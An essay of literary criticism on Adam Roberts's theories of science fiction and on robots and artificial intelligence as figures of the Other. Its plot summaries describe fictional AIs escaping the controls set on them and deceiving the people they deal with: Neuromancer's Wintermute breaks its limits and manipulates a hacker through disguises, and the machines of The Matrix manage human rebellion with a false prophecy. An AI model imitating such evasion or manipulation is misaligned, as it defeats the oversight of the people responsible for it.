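# Adam Roberts on robots and artificial intelligence in the history of science fiction

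## The two books and Roberts's account of the novum

Adam Roberts (born 1965) is a British science fiction novelist and critic, and a professor of nineteenth-century literature at Royal Holloway, University of London. His first novel, *Salt*, and his first book about the genre both came out in 2000, according to the entry *Roberts, Adam* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, and he has written both fiction and criticism since. In his criticism, he roughly divides science fiction (SF) into three main types of story, about travel through space, travel through time, and imaginary machines, which include robots, computers and cyborgs (beings part organism and part machine).

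Roberts makes most of his argument in two books. The shorter is *Science Fiction* (2000), a student introduction in Routledge's New Critical Idiom series, with a chapter called "Technology and metaphor" that covers spaceships, robots and cyberspace. For the revised edition (2006), he wrote a new conclusion and reworked every other chapter. The longer book is *The History of Science Fiction*. Palgrave Macmillan published the first edition (2006) on 28 November 2005 with a copyright date of 2006, so sources differ on the year. The second edition (2016) is close to a new book, with 524 pages to the first edition's 368. Roberts (2016) says in the preface that it has sixteen chapters instead of fourteen and that he rewrote large portions from scratch. It adds full chapters on the Middle Ages and the twenty-first century, and gives a fuller version of his thesis that modern SF grew out of the Reformation.

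### Three definitions

Both books open by trying to define the genre, and both start from Darko Suvin, the critic whose *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction* (1979) gave the field much of its vocabulary. Suvin says SF depends on "the presence and interaction of estrangement and cognition". Estrangement, a term from the playwright Bertolt Brecht that is more often translated as "alienation", refers to whatever in a text makes the everyday world look strange. Cognition is the reader's effort to understand the strange world by reasoning about it. In the 2006 *Science Fiction*, Roberts explains that Suvin requires both because a book of pure estrangement would be unintelligible and one of pure cognition would be science or documentary. Together they form cognitive estrangement, which is triggered by the novum (Latin for "new thing"), the device, artefact or premise that makes the story's world differ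 from the reader's. Examples include H. G. Wells's time machine and the absence of fixed gender in Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*.

A novum needs a material explanation, which Roberts illustrates by comparing two stories of transformation. In Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, a man wakes up as a giant insect, and Kafka never explains why, because he cares about what happens to the man afterwards. In Ian Watson's *The Jonah Kit* (1975), a human mind ends up inside a whale, and Watson explains this with a machine that reads brainwave patterns and maps them on to another brain. Booksellers shelve Watson as SF and Kafka elsewhere. The difference is that Watson offers a material cause, not that his science is true, since neither event is possible.

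The cause does not have to be good science, either. Physicists rule out travel faster than light, but SF writers use it constantly, with some technical patter to make it sound plausible. Larry Niven's *Ringworld* (1970) first appeared with bad engineering errors, and Niven revised it after fans complained. Roberts quotes the novelist Gwyneth Jones, who says the fans had challenged Niven's "appearance of command over the language of science". That standard is weaker than accuracy, and it makes SF less dependent on strict deduction.

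In the *History*, Roberts sets two other definitions next to Suvin's. One is by Damien Broderick, a critic and novelist, who defines SF as the storytelling native to cultures going through the upheavals in knowledge that came with industrial production and its aftermath. These stories use "metaphoric strategies and metonymic tactics" and draw on a shared "mega-text", meaning all previously published SF. They put less emphasis on fine writing and characterisation, and focus more on objects than on the people who use them.

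Samuel Delany, another novelist and critic, doubts that subject matter defines SF and treats the genre as a way of reading. In a realist novel, "her world exploded" is a metaphor for some private catastrophe, but a reader of SF has to allow that a planet may have blown up. "He turned on his left side" might describe a restless sleeper, or someone switching on the left half of a mechanical body. Delany's reader keeps asking what must be different about the story's world for anyone to say the sentence in the normal way.

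Roberts does not favour any one definition of SF. He finds that they agree only that SF involves a world unlike the reader's, and adds that the unlikeness usually comes from hardware that has become "reified with use": the spaceship, the alien, the robot, the time machine. A reviewer for Strange Horizons, an online SF magazine, thought his loose handling of the question "satisfyingly airy". Roberts's remark about hardware implies that a robot in a new story hardly needs introducing. Readers have met hundreds of them in Broderick's mega-text, so the novum that ought to estrange them has become familiar.

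### The bone and the spaceship

By 2019 Roberts had his own definition of science fiction, which he admitted was eccentric. In *How I Define Science Fiction*, a short essay for the Nordic journal *Fafnir*, he explains it through a cut in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Near the start of the film, a prehistoric primate throws a bone into the sky. The camera follows it up, and just as it begins to fall, Kubrick cuts to a spacecraft in orbit, millions of years later. Roberts says the cut is "about" human beings and their tools, the violence they do with them, and the spaceship as one more prosthesis, but he thinks any such list loses what makes the moment work. For him, SF is "more like a poetic image than it is a scientific proposition".

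The theory behind this comes from the linguist Roman Jakobson, who argued that anyone who speaks or writes both combines words and selects them. In "the robot opened the door", the speaker combines words into a sequence in which each leads on to the next. The speaker also selects "robot" over "machine" or "butler", which could have filled the same slot because they are alike in some respect. Jakobson named combination after metonymy, which calls a thing by something connected with it ("the crown" for the monarch), and selection after metaphor, which calls a thing by something else that it resembles ("Achilles is a lion"). Prose, with its plots and chains of cause and effect, tends towards combination, while poetry tends towards selection.

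Roberts treats extrapolation as metonymic, in that it starts from a machine and works out one consequence after another. He treats the novum as metaphorical, a "reified or externalised embodiment" of metaphor's logic. In other words, it is a comparison turned into an object that characters can climb inside or run away from. He had given a computer example in an earlier interview, Ash's *Science Fiction Classics*. Saying that a dull office job is like being trapped in a computer simulation is a simile. In *The Matrix* the office really is a simulation, and making the comparison literal produces many oddities that the simile did not contain. This is close to Delany's exploding world, and Roberts credits Delany with the idea that SF is a metaphorical literature.

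By this standard, the over-familiar robot is something like a dead metaphor such as "the leg of a table", which readers still understand but no longer experience as an imaginative leap.

Roberts says that Jakobson developed the distinction between metaphor and metonymy through work with autistic children, who understood metonymy and tended to miss metaphor. He then guesses, while admitting that he has no hard data, that an unusual share of SF fans are autistic, and wonders whether this explains their taste for extrapolation. But the Jakobson essay he cites in his note is about aphasia, the loss of language that commonly follows brain damage, and it describes some patients who lose selection and others who lose combination. This mistake doesn't undermine the distinction, but it leaves the guess about fans with little support.

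The cut in *2001* is also less purely metaphorical than Roberts makes it. The bone is a weapon and a tool, and the spacecraft is a tool that descends from it through a long line of others. The cut leaves out the middle of this causal chain, which makes it metonymy by Jakobson's test. Kubrick also matches the objects' shape and movement, so that a viewer sees one *as* the other before thinking of any history that joins them. Roberts is right that people remember this match.

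### Clarke's computer

One of Roberts's examples of the leap is Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), a story about a computer. Roberts gives it a single sentence, saying that its "scrupulously rational computational logic" moves into impossibility at the very end.

A Tibetan monastery hires a computer from an American firm to list all the possible names of God, a task its monks have been doing by hand for three centuries. The names have at most nine letters, in an alphabet the monks devised. The job would take fifteen thousand years by hand, but the computer can do it in a hundred days. Late in the work, the two engineers sent to run it learn that the monks believe God made humanity to compile the list, and that when it is complete the world will have served its purpose and will end. The engineers don't believe this, but they worry about how the monks will react when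 the last name prints and nothing happens, so they arrange to be on their way to the airfield by then. As they ride down in the dark, one of them looks up and sees that "without any fuss, the stars were going out."

Nearly everything in Clarke's story can be extrapolated from a computer modified to print letters instead of digits. The arithmetic is plausible. An alphabet of thirteen letters yields about 10.6 billion nine-letter strings, so nine billion is a reasonable figure once the monks have excluded the combinations their rules forbid. Printing them in a hundred days would require a little over a thousand names a second, which is fast for a 1953 printer but not absurd. The engineers' early departure is also sensible, since they are sceptics who expect the prophecy to fail in front of the people who believe it.

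The last sentence does not follow from the computer, since no speed of printing could put out a star. The stars also lie at very different distances, and their light takes years, often centuries, to arrive. To vanish on one night, they would have to have died at different times, most of them long before the monks hired the machine. A reader who keeps extrapolating at this point gets nonsense. Clarke has replaced one description of the evening with another. The engineers have been minding a print run, and it turns out that they were assisting at a rite. The machine has not changed, and the same sheets of paper fit both descriptions. This is Jakobson's axis of selection, on which one term takes the place of another.

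A defender of extrapolation could reply that Clarke has told the reader what the monks believe, and that the ending follows logically if their theology is added as a premise: the list is finished, so the world stops. This seems correct as far as it goes, and it even helps Roberts, who compares the effect to a knight's move in chess, straight ahead and then to one side, and insists that the sideways step must not be arbitrary. But until the last sentence the reader, like the engineers, takes the theology only as something the monks believe. The shock comes from learning that it is true, and the reader could not have predicted this by extrapolation.

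### The case for extrapolation

Roberts concedes that most fans and critics would still define SF by extrapolation, and he calls their view perfectly sensible. It separates SF from fantasy, since someone writing about a colony on Mars has to respect what astronomers know about the planet, while someone writing about a wizard has no such duty. Its supporters also say that large improbabilities "bounce" readers out of a book, though Roberts doubts this. Another advantage, which he does not mention, is that readers can dispute an extrapolated story in a way that they can't dispute a poetic image. They can object that the invention would never have those effects, which is an objection about the world as well as the book.

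Mark Bould and Steven Shaviro take a more plural view in *This is Not a Science Fiction Textbook* (2024). They say that SF sometimes extrapolates, by pushing widespread surveillance or unending war to a logical extreme, sometimes speculates about potentials still hidden in the present, and sometimes fabulates, or makes up new kinds of story. If they are right, Roberts has mistaken one part of what SF does for the whole.

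Roberts's own books partly support the opposing view. In *Science Fiction* (2006), he wrote that the genre's strength lay in "the systematic working out of the consequences of a difference". In the 2016 preface to the *History*, he still considered systematisation "instrumental to the way the genre works", but in the *Fafnir* essay three years later he called worldbuilding "ancillary".

The preface and the essay are compatible. An instrument is a means, and in the essay Roberts says that worldbuilding belongs to the system of an SF text, while the point of the text is transport, the moment that carries the reader away. He calls that moment the "prestige", a term the novelist Christopher Priest invented for the payoff of a conjuring trick, and grants that it depends on the setup and the performance. Broderick's phrase had already joined the two, with metaphor as the strategy and metonymy as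 the tactics. The 2006 sentence is harder to reconcile with the essay. If the strength of SF lies in working out consequences, then working them out is more than a means, and the likeliest explanation is that Roberts changed his mind.

The system and the leap do not always conflict. Roberts cites Isaac Asimov's "Nightfall" (1941), in which a carefully built society falls apart at the sight of the stars. The planet has six suns and goes dark about once in two thousand years. Its astronomers work out the date beforehand and expect people to lose their minds, which they do. The story's sublime moment is the last step of its extrapolation.

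The essay therefore falls short as a definition of SF. Roberts finds the same structure in jokes and much the same uplift in fantasy. At one point he uses his test to tell "a mediocre novum from a great one", which makes it a standard for judging SF, and a good one. To separate SF from a joke or a ghost story, he would still need the material cause that separated Watson from Kafka.

Roberts prefers SF as an encounter with otherness, and he admits that this is a bias and partly political. In Tom Godwin's 1954 story "The Cold Equations", a pilot puts a young stowaway out into space because his ship doesn't have enough fuel to carry her. Roberts has little patience with readers who think physics proves the pilot was right. He doesn't take the argument further, but it could be extended, since Godwin decided how much fuel the ship would carry. Working out consequences can make an author's choice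 look like a law of nature.

He also distinguishes sharply between extrapolation and forecasting. The first chapter of his 2000 book has a section titled "Prediction and nostalgia", and when Ash raised the subject of prediction, Roberts answered that it is not SF's business. His example was Jules Verne, who in 1865 imagined a moon capsule launched from Florida. Roberts says its dimensions match those of Apollo, but he considers both the location and the dimensions coincidences. Verne also had the capsule fired from a giant cannon, which would have crushed everyone aboard, and had the travellers open a window in space to throw out a dead dog. Roberts thinks these errors do the book no harm, because Verne was enlarging the technology of his own century into something vivid. In his view, SF is right about the future only in showing that it will differ from the present.

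Suvin (2022) recalls that he would once have opened a talk by calling SF "a hidden parable" about its own times, though he now stresses that readers, including critics, always read from a particular place in history. Roberts thinks novums embody metaphors, but he flatly rejects the idea that critics should decode them. He thinks it foolish to treat every rocket as a phallus, or to read the villains of Hydra, from the Marvel comics, as the Nazi party under another name. His claim is about the structure of metaphor, whatever the subject of a given metaphor.

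Roberts does not always keep to this. Talking to Ash, he called Frankenstein's monster a "weird symbolisation" of the child, and he rejected the reading of *The Time Machine* as an allegory of social class but offered his own equation: "The time machine is science fiction." This equation also decodes the story, though it gives it a literary meaning rather than a sociological one.

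## The robot as a figure of the Other

The 2000 edition of Roberts's *Science Fiction* does not discuss robots until its fifth chapter, "Technology and metaphor", which follows chapters on definition, history, gender and race. By then, readers are used to looking for the Other after a long discussion of women, aliens and race. The Other is the critics' name for whatever a person or a culture defines as not itself. The technology chapter ends with a case study of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984). It has no section on cyborgs, although the jacket lists them among the book's main concepts.

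### The thread of difference

The first chapter has a section called "Difference". *Nonhuman Entanglements in Adam Roberts's Science Fiction* (2024) quotes a passage in which Roberts calls SF an "encounter with difference" and the novum an "embodiment of alterity", or otherness. If the story's world is too remote, he says, the book "loses purchase" or becomes escapism, and if it is too close, the author might as well have written a realist novel. In *The ABCs of Science Fiction* (2001), a review of the book, Carl Freedman calls difference its "guiding thread".

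Roberts traces the figure of the Other back to Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667), a poem he treats as a forerunner of SF, though only as Romantic writers such as William Blake and Mary Shelley read it. Blake thought Milton had taken the Devil's side without knowing it, and on that reading the poem is the first serious and partly sympathetic portrait of an extreme outsider. According to Freedman, Roberts then judges later outsiders against Milton's Satan. The comparison suits artificial beings, since the creature in Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) reads Milton and sees himself in Satan.

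Freedman thought the chapter on gender was the weakest. In it, Roberts complains that a "feminist agenda" hijacks Joanna Russ's *The Female Man* (1975). This is an odd complaint from a critic who values SF for its encounters with difference, because Russ's anger is part of what a male reader of her novel has to encounter.

The chapter on race is better, and its reading of alien abduction comes closest to what a critic might do with robots. In *The X-Files*, technologically superior strangers kidnap people and violate their bodies. Roberts reads this as the Atlantic slave trade retold with white middle-class Americans as the victims. He then turns to the *Xenogenesis* trilogy (1987–1989) by the African American novelist Octavia Butler, which uses the same plot but gives the meeting of species a hopeful side. His reading of *The X-Files* is persuasive, but in 2019 he called this kind of decoding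 foolish.

In the 2006 edition of *Science Fiction*, Roberts gives another example, which connects race with technology. In John Kessel's *Good News from Outer Space* (1989), characters plan to undermine racism by putting a drug that changes skin colour into the American water supply. In John Updike's *Brazil* (1994), a black boy and a white girl exchange skin colours, but Updike gives no cause. Roberts calls Kessel's drug "a concrete and material symbol". The drug changes who counts as different, whereas in a robot story the technology is itself the outsider.

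### From difference to the robot

On this view, SF stages encounters with difference, and machines are one form that difference takes. A story about a robot is therefore also about how people treat what they see as other than themselves.

The conclusion needs a third premise, that a robot is enough like a person to be wronged but different enough that someone could think the wrong doesn't count. A spaceship is also a machine unlike anything in the reader's world, yet no reader asks whether its crew treat it fairly.

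In *The Trouble of Robot Bodies*, Dunstan (2026) identifies having a body, often modelled on a human or an animal, as one of two features that set robots apart from other interactive technologies. In *Let Robots Be Robots*, a talk written in 2019, Schnapp describes the robot as the only machine that routinely shows humanity its own image. People build it as a slave or a toy, then imagine it returning as a rival or a replacement.

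Gary K. Wolfe attributed the worry about robots to their replacing human work. In a 1979 essay that Siglé (2021) quotes in *From monsters to mediators*, he asks where it will stop once a machine has replaced a single human function. Endersby (2022) describes a case that fits this account, the self-acting spinning mule used in cotton mills. It appeared in British factories in 1835, and mill owners installed it to end strikes. It became known as the Iron Man, and one description credited it with the "thought, feeling, and tact of the experienced workman". Doing the workman's job was enough to make it a rival, even though it was a long frame of spindles with no face or limbs.

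In *The Artificial Alien*, Klass asks whether a machine is a robot because of its brain, its limbs or the way it moves, and whether it would still be a robot inside a featureless box. Whether the machine was in a box would have mattered little to a spinner on strike in 1835.

Some experimental evidence also supports the last step of the argument. Siglé cites a 2012 study in which Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt showed people the same picture of a robot and varied only whether it belonged to the participants' own group. Participants rated the robot more favourably, and saw it as more human, when it did. The study shows that people can apply their usual distinctions between insiders and outsiders to a machine, though it doesn't show that novelists write about robots with this in mind.

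### Robots, aliens and cyborgs

The alien, the robot and the cyborg are Others for different reasons. An alien comes from somewhere else and has a history in which humans played no part, so stories about aliens tend to be about contact, invasion or trade. A robot is designed and usually owned by humans, who are partly responsible for whatever is strange about it. This is why robot stories so often concern obedience, labour and what makers owe the things they make. A cyborg combines self and Other in a single body. The hero of *RoboCop* (1987) keeps his brain and vital organs inside a mechanical frame, which raises the question of how much of the man is left.

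Siglé accepts such associations as rough generalisations. She adds the android, an artificial being made to look human, which suits stories about identity. But she warns that the links are only conventions, and her best example is the killer played by Arnold Schwarzenegger in the *Terminator* films. It calls itself a cybernetic organism, passes for human while it wears its synthetic skin, and is plainly a robot without it. It is the villain in the first film and a protector in the second, though it is built the same way, so a viewer could not predict from the label whose side it will be on.

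The label "artificial alien", from Klass's title, likens the robot to a visitor from space, and *Estranged Predictions* (2025) offers some evidence that SF writers make the same connection. The study used RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words, to find what could replace words for machines, a kind of substitution close to Jakobson's idea of selection. In a general collection of novels, the replacements were mostly gods and angels, with a few monsters and devils. In SF they covered a wider range, including spirits, demons and aliens. The evidence is indirect, because RoBERTa's predictions also reflect the text it was trained on, but it suggests that a machine in fiction can be an outsider above humans, like a god, as well as one below them, like a slave or servant.

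### Gibson's shark

In *Neuromancer*, a hacker named Case connects his nervous system to cyberspace, where the data of banks and corporations appear to him as shapes in a dark space. An archive of Gibson criticism quotes a passage from the case study in *Science Fiction* in which Roberts finds an "almost small-minded literalism" in this. His example is a security program that takes the form of a shark and scatters signs of ill omen around itself. Roberts says that in Gibson's cyberspace the program "actually is an angry shark, at least in the world it inhabits," whereas an ordinary writer could call it a shark just to mean that it is dangerous.

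The example also shows how fiction can turn a machine into an Other. A computer program has no appearance, and most people could read its code without feeling anything. Gibson gives his program the body of an animal that swimmers fear and can't reason with. Readers know at once how to feel about the program, although they know almost nothing about how it works.

However, Roberts has put the shark on the wrong side. Gibson's "shark thing" takes shape, among tumbling skulls and unlucky dice, inside a Chinese virus that Case and his allies are using to break into a corporation's system. It is their weapon, and Case rides it through the defences. Gibson explains that so much information in one place overwhelms the matrix, his other name for cyberspace, and sets off dreamlike images. The shark is therefore partly an image that Case's mind supplies when he meets something he has no way of seeing.

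Roberts's general point still holds, since the program does take the form of a shark and does break through. But the scene now bears differently on otherness, because the most frightening thing in cyberspace is helping the hero and the reader sides with it too.

Freedman had called the book careless in matters both small and large. He pointed out, for instance, that Suvin had taken the word "novum" from the philosopher Ernst Bloch, yet Roberts still credited Suvin with coining it in the 2006 edition. Freedman's much more serious complaint was that pages 148–51, in the technology chapter, reproduce the argument of his own 1984 article on Philip K. Dick, in places word for word, and that Roberts mentions the article only as the source of a quotation from Dick. He allowed that this may have been inadvertent. If he is right about the overlap, those pages are poor evidence of what Roberts himself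 thought about machines.

### Minds without bodies

*Neuromancer* also contains two artificial intelligences, Wintermute and Neuromancer, which are a harder case because they have no bodies for anyone to mistreat. A wealthy family's company owns them, and a police force named after Alan Turing watches for any AI that tries to become more intelligent. Wintermute recruits Case to break the controls that keep it from merging with Neuromancer.

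An artificial mind can unsettle readers without a robot's body, or even a face. In one of the best-known scenes in *Neuromancer*, each phone in a row of public telephones rings once as Case walks past, because the artificial intelligence Wintermute wants to speak to him.

Part of the story fits the argument about outsiders well. Wintermute is property, the law forbids it to grow, and it plans to escape, so a reader could see it as a slave breaking free. A reader could also notice how readily the Turing police would destroy it. One of them tells Case that people once only dreamed of pacts with demons, which is the same substitution as in *Estranged Predictions*.

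The reading goes wrong about sympathy. Wintermute talks to Case in the forms of people he knows, chosen for their effect on him, so any sympathy Case feels is a response to a disguise. A recording of a dead hacker's mind warns Case that an AI's motives are hard to grasp because it isn't human. The recording adds that it isn't human itself, but responds like one. This distinguishes two kinds of being that the word "Other" conflates: one that people have shut out although it resembles them, and one that they do not understand at all.

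At the end of Gibson's Neuromancer, the two artificial intelligences merge, and the merged mind wants neither revenge nor equal rights. It tells Case that it has found another of its kind to talk to, in the Centauri system. Humans have become less interesting to it. A story about slavery could also end with former slaves turning away from their owners, but Gibson's ending depends on a mind that can spread through all of cyberspace, which no human outsider could do.

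### Losing the machine

Reading a robot as a human outsider in disguise, such as a slave or an immigrant, can make readers overlook that someone could copy it, switch it off or design it to enjoy serving. The comparison also risks demeaning the people it is supposed to help, because it likens them to appliances. It can also reverse the history. The mill owners bought the Iron Man to defeat striking workers, although it might look like a symbol of the exploited worker.

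Roberts's 2006 preface to the *History* offers the beginnings of an answer in its discussion of utopias, which some critics leave out of SF because they are satires on the author's own society. Roberts has some sympathy with this view, since he clings, "perhaps naively", to the belief that the worlds of the best SF are more than altered versions of ours. He says the genre has "a genuine and radical will to otherness". By that standard, a robot that is only a human character in a metal body is a failure of imagination, and a critic who reads every robot that way misses the otherness in the best SF.

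In 2019 Roberts described SF as being about "hospitality to the alien", to the new and strange, "and therefore to the marginal and the oppressed". The "therefore" needs more support, because a gay or trans reader is not strange in the way that an intelligence spread through a computer network is, and may reasonably object to sharing a category with it. Still, "hospitality" is a better word here than "symbolism", because a host can welcome a guest without first deciding whom the guest resembles. Readers who get used to welcoming imaginary beings may become readier to welcome their neighbours, even if the beings don't stand for those neighbours, though Roberts offers no evidence for this.

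This answer is in tension with his definition of SF as metaphor, because a metaphor needs some likeness and a completely alien machine would offer none. Gibson's shark metaphor makes a program imaginable by hiding what is strange about it. The best defence is that a metaphor also depends on difference. A reader told that Achilles is a lion understands that he is still a man. Similarly, a reader can see Wintermute as a slave and still notice where the likeness fails, and so recognise what is distinct about the machine.

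In Roberts's own novel *Bête* (2014), activists implant artificial intelligence in farm animals, which begin to talk. A farmer about to slaughter a cow has to listen to it argue for its life, and he can't tell whether the cow or the chip is speaking. Treating the voice as a symbol of animal suffering would let him avoid the possibility that it belongs to a machine.

*Reading Robots* (DeFalco, 2025) argues that the opposition between a machine and its meaning is too simple even outside fiction. Engineers take ideas from *Star Wars* and Pixar films, and choose a real robot's shape, voice and gestures for their effect on users. DeFalco concludes that real robots are also representations, which people can read much as they read a character. Her analysis of the film *I Am Mother* (2019) pays close attention to the machine. The robot that raises a human child has a hulking metal body and a soft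 female voice, and turns out to be one of many bodies controlled by a single intelligence. DeFalco connects this networked existence with its indifference to individual lives, a connection that a critic who saw only a bad mother would miss.

Her argument works best for robots built to keep people company, since their makers plan what the robots will express. A machine built for another purpose also has properties that nobody chose for their meaning, such as its weight or the reach of its arm. Sandry studies people who work with bomb-disposal robots and with AUR, a robotic desk lamp, and recommends a "tempered" habit of treating such machines as if they were people or animals. This habit helps the team communicate with the machine, provided they keep a sense of its otherness and respect what it can do that they can't. A bomb-disposal robot can be destroyed in place of a person, and a team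 that forgot it was a machine might hesitate to send it.

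## Machines in place of magic: Roberts's history of the genre

In the *History*, Roberts connects the machine with the priest and the wizard as well as the outsider. He argues that SF separated from older fantastic writing around 1600, and that devices then took over the role of magic. When he accepted the commission, he expected to start in the early nineteenth century, as most histories of the genre do, but he changed his plan after finding many earlier texts that seemed to him plainly SF.

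### From the Moon to the stake

Roberts begins his history with the novels of ancient Greece, many of which describe long voyages. A Greek could in theory have sailed to Sicily or past Gibraltar, but not to the Moon, where Antonius Diogenes sent his characters. Roberts considers this turn upwards a radical change in the traveller's tale, and he treats voyages to other worlds as the trunk from which the rest of SF branches.

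He then finds more than a thousand years in which nobody wrote SF. The genre resumes with three books about the Moon: Johannes Kepler's *Somnium* (1634), Francis Godwin's *The Man in the Moone* (1638) and Cyrano de Bergerac's *L'autre monde* (1657). He sees an almost unbroken line from these books to the present, and he explains the gap before them with the Reformation thesis.

Part of the explanation is that Protestant countries gave scientists more room to speculate. Roberts says René Descartes settled in Holland in 1629 partly because the Catholic Church had recently condemned Galileo's astronomy. But Galileo's trial took place four years later, in 1633, although the Church had already condemned Copernicus's theory in 1616.

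The other part is theological. In 1600 the authorities in Rome burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno, who had argued that the universe is infinite and contains innumerable worlds. Dante had put inhabitants on other planets three centuries earlier, and the Church thought him pious. Roberts takes his explanation of the difference from the critic William Empson. Dante's heavens were an extension of the Earth, and one Christ could redeem everyone in them. If there are countless separate worlds, either God has left their people unsaved or Christ has died on all of them, in which case the crucifixion is no longer a unique event.

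Seventeenth-century writers did worry about this. When Godwin's hero meets the people of the Moon, he exclaims "Jesus Maria", and they fall to their knees. John Wilkins, who also published a book about the Moon in 1638, wondered whether its inhabitants descended from Adam and how they might be saved.

Bruno is a less clear-cut symbol than Roberts needs. In the review *The History of Science Fiction (Second Edition) by Adam Roberts*, Smits says that the Inquisition burned him for his religious and philosophical views as well as his astronomy. He had also denied central Christian doctrines, and both the Calvinists of Geneva and the Lutherans of Helmstedt had excommunicated him. His death shows that Rome was dangerous for a man with his opinions, but it doesn't show that Protestants would have welcomed them.

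Roberts then contrasts two ways of imagining the world. For a Catholic, the communion bread becomes the body of Christ, while for a Protestant, he says, it is a symbol and remains "wholly material and bready". (This describes Calvinists better than Lutherans, who believe that Christ's body is really present.) A sacramental imagination of the Catholic kind still produces stories with magic, such as romances, Gothic tales and J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Stories from a materialist imagination still have marvels, but devices perform them.

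Roberts says SF comes out of the "dialectic", or continuing argument, between the Protestant and Catholic imaginations. He does not mean that Protestants write SF and Catholics write fantasy, and he finds the Catholic strand in most good SF, whoever wrote it. Fans' categories fall on the same spectrum, with "hard" SF nearer to technology and "soft" SF nearer to magic.

*Somnium* shows why he needs this qualification. Smits quotes him calling it "the first unambiguously science fiction novel", yet Kepler's travellers reach the Moon with the help of demons. Kepler also has them drugged against the shock of take-off and gives them damp sponges to breathe through, and he uses astronomy to work out how the sky would look from the lunar surface. He uses both devices and magic, so the book is a poor example of devices replacing magic.

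### The machine in the priest's role

Roberts's main claim about machines, which follows from this, is that a technological artefact almost always takes the role in SF that a priest has in fantasy. He regards a wizard as a form of priest, so that "there is always a priest in fantasy". A priest stands between ordinary people and a power they can't reach by themselves. In SF, on this view, people go to a machine instead.

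Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" fits the theme of machines replacing magic very well, since a computer takes over a religious task that monks had been doing by hand. But it does not fit what Roberts says about Clarke. He cites Clarke's dictum that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and points out that it turns all magic into technology. He concludes that Clarke leaves no place for Catholic SF, and adds that the sequels to *2001* explain the original's mysterious ending in material terms. In "The Nine Billion Names of God", however, the monks are right, and no technology explains why the stars go out.

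Gene Wolfe's *Long Sun* novels (1993–96) are one of Roberts's fullest examples. They take place inside a huge rotating spaceship, which has been travelling for so many generations that the passengers have forgotten it is a ship. The hero, Silk, is a humble priest whose gods appear on "windows", which are advanced television screens. Over the series, the gods turn out to be the downloaded personalities of people who lived long ago, several of whom have gone mad in their electronic surroundings. Roberts calls this a Protestant plot because it exposes the apparently supernatural as technology.

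But Roberts says that Wolfe, a Catholic, cannot give magic up. The first novel opens with a revelation that comes to Silk from the Outsider, a god who is not on the screens and has no technological explanation. A doctor suggests that a burst blood vessel in Silk's brain caused the vision, so the reader has a material explanation here too. The false gods are more interesting to a reader who cares about thinking machines. They are minds that run on a computer, and they have power over people mainly because their worshippers do not know what they are.

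In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989), a priest wonders whether Christ is a universal saviour or only a local one. He finds an isolated people who all carry a glowing cross on their chests and takes it as proof that Christ is universal, but the cross is a parasite. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), malign machine intelligences use a sadistic creature called the Shrike to torture human beings, in order to draw a spirit of compassion out of hiding and destroy it. Roberts reads this as a galaxy-wide battle between Christ and Satan in all but name.

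That puts the machines in the Devil's place, though his formula puts them in the priest's. Simmons's later *Endymion* novels fit the formula better. In them, the Catholic Church offers its members resurrection in this life, using the cross-shaped parasite and secret help from the machine intelligences. A sacrament has become a working technology, and the priests depend on the machines to supply it.

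Roberts also names Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) and the *Matrix* films among the classics that express this argument between science and magic. In *Metropolis*, a young woman, Maria, preaches patience to exploited workers in front of an array of crosses. The inventor Rotwang gives his robot her face, and the machine literally takes the preacher's place and incites the workers to riot. When the crowd discovers the damage, it burns the robot at the stake as a witch, and the human features melt away to show the metal.

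In *The Matrix* (1999), an Oracle has prophesied the coming of a saviour, who turns out to be Neo. The second film reveals that the Oracle is a computer program and that the machines use the prophecy to manage human rebellion, which is the same kind of unmasking as in Wolfe. But at the end of that film Neo stops a group of machines by raising his hand outside the simulation, where he should have no such power, so something like Wolfe's Outsider has returned to the story.

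Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941) takes the pattern furthest. A robot on a space station decides that beings as feeble as humans cannot have built it, and founds a religion around the station's Energy Converter, with itself as the prophet. The engineers fail to argue it out of this belief, but leave it alone once they notice that it runs the station perfectly as a service to its Master. *Book Review Science Fiction and Catholicism*, a review in *Fafnir* of a book by the critic Jim Clarke, presents the story as the epitome of SF's interest in religious authority. The priest and the god are both machines, and their religion no longer needs the humans, who know the truth.

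### Technology fiction

Roberts treats stories about machines as a branch of the travel tale. A long voyage needs complicated equipment, including ships, navigational instruments, weapons and the means of keeping people alive away from land. Inventions therefore entered the genre as things that travellers used or came across. His early example is Charles Sorel's *Gazettes et nouvelles ordinaires de divers pays lointains* (1632), a book of news from faraway countries that includes an android woman who speaks all the world's languages. During the nineteenth century, stories about machines separated from the travel tale. Roberts calls Jules Verne the first great genius of this "technology fiction", and thinks it had arguably become the dominant form of SF by the twentieth century.

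Sorel's android also fits Roberts's larger argument. She can speak foreign languages because somebody made her that way, whereas the apostles in the Bible receive that power by a miracle at Pentecost.

The name "technology fiction" is partly a correction of "science fiction", since Roberts says that most SF since the Industrial Revolution has had much more to do with machines than with mathematics, geology or chemistry. Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* (1884), set in a two-dimensional world, belongs to a small tradition of stories built on mathematical ideas. Robot stories seldom depend on a scientific theory in this way. Asimov's "positronic" brains, for example, have an impressive name but no theory behind them.

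Artificial people probably did not enter literature as travellers' curiosities, though. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak, and wheeled tripods that attend the gods by themselves. SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* adds that Aristotle imagined such tripods replacing slaves. In medieval legend, the friar Roger Bacon had a talking brass head. None of these stories depends on a voyage. Roberts could reasonably answer that these figures belong to the magical tradition, because a god made the maidservants and the storytellers usually suspected a demon in the head. But then Sorel's android looks more like an old figure with a new explanation than an offshoot of the voyage to the Moon.

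Sorel raises another difficulty, because France was mainly Catholic. In the 2016 preface Roberts stresses that French writers dominated SF from the seventeenth century into the nineteenth, and complains that English-speaking fans have forgotten this. His explanation of the gap implies that the Dutch, the English and the north Germans should have dominated it. He accounts for the French by saying that a sceptical Catholic, such as Descartes or Voltaire, could also have the imagination he calls Protestant. Used this way, "Protestant" describes an attitude to evidence more than membership of a church.

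### Enframing

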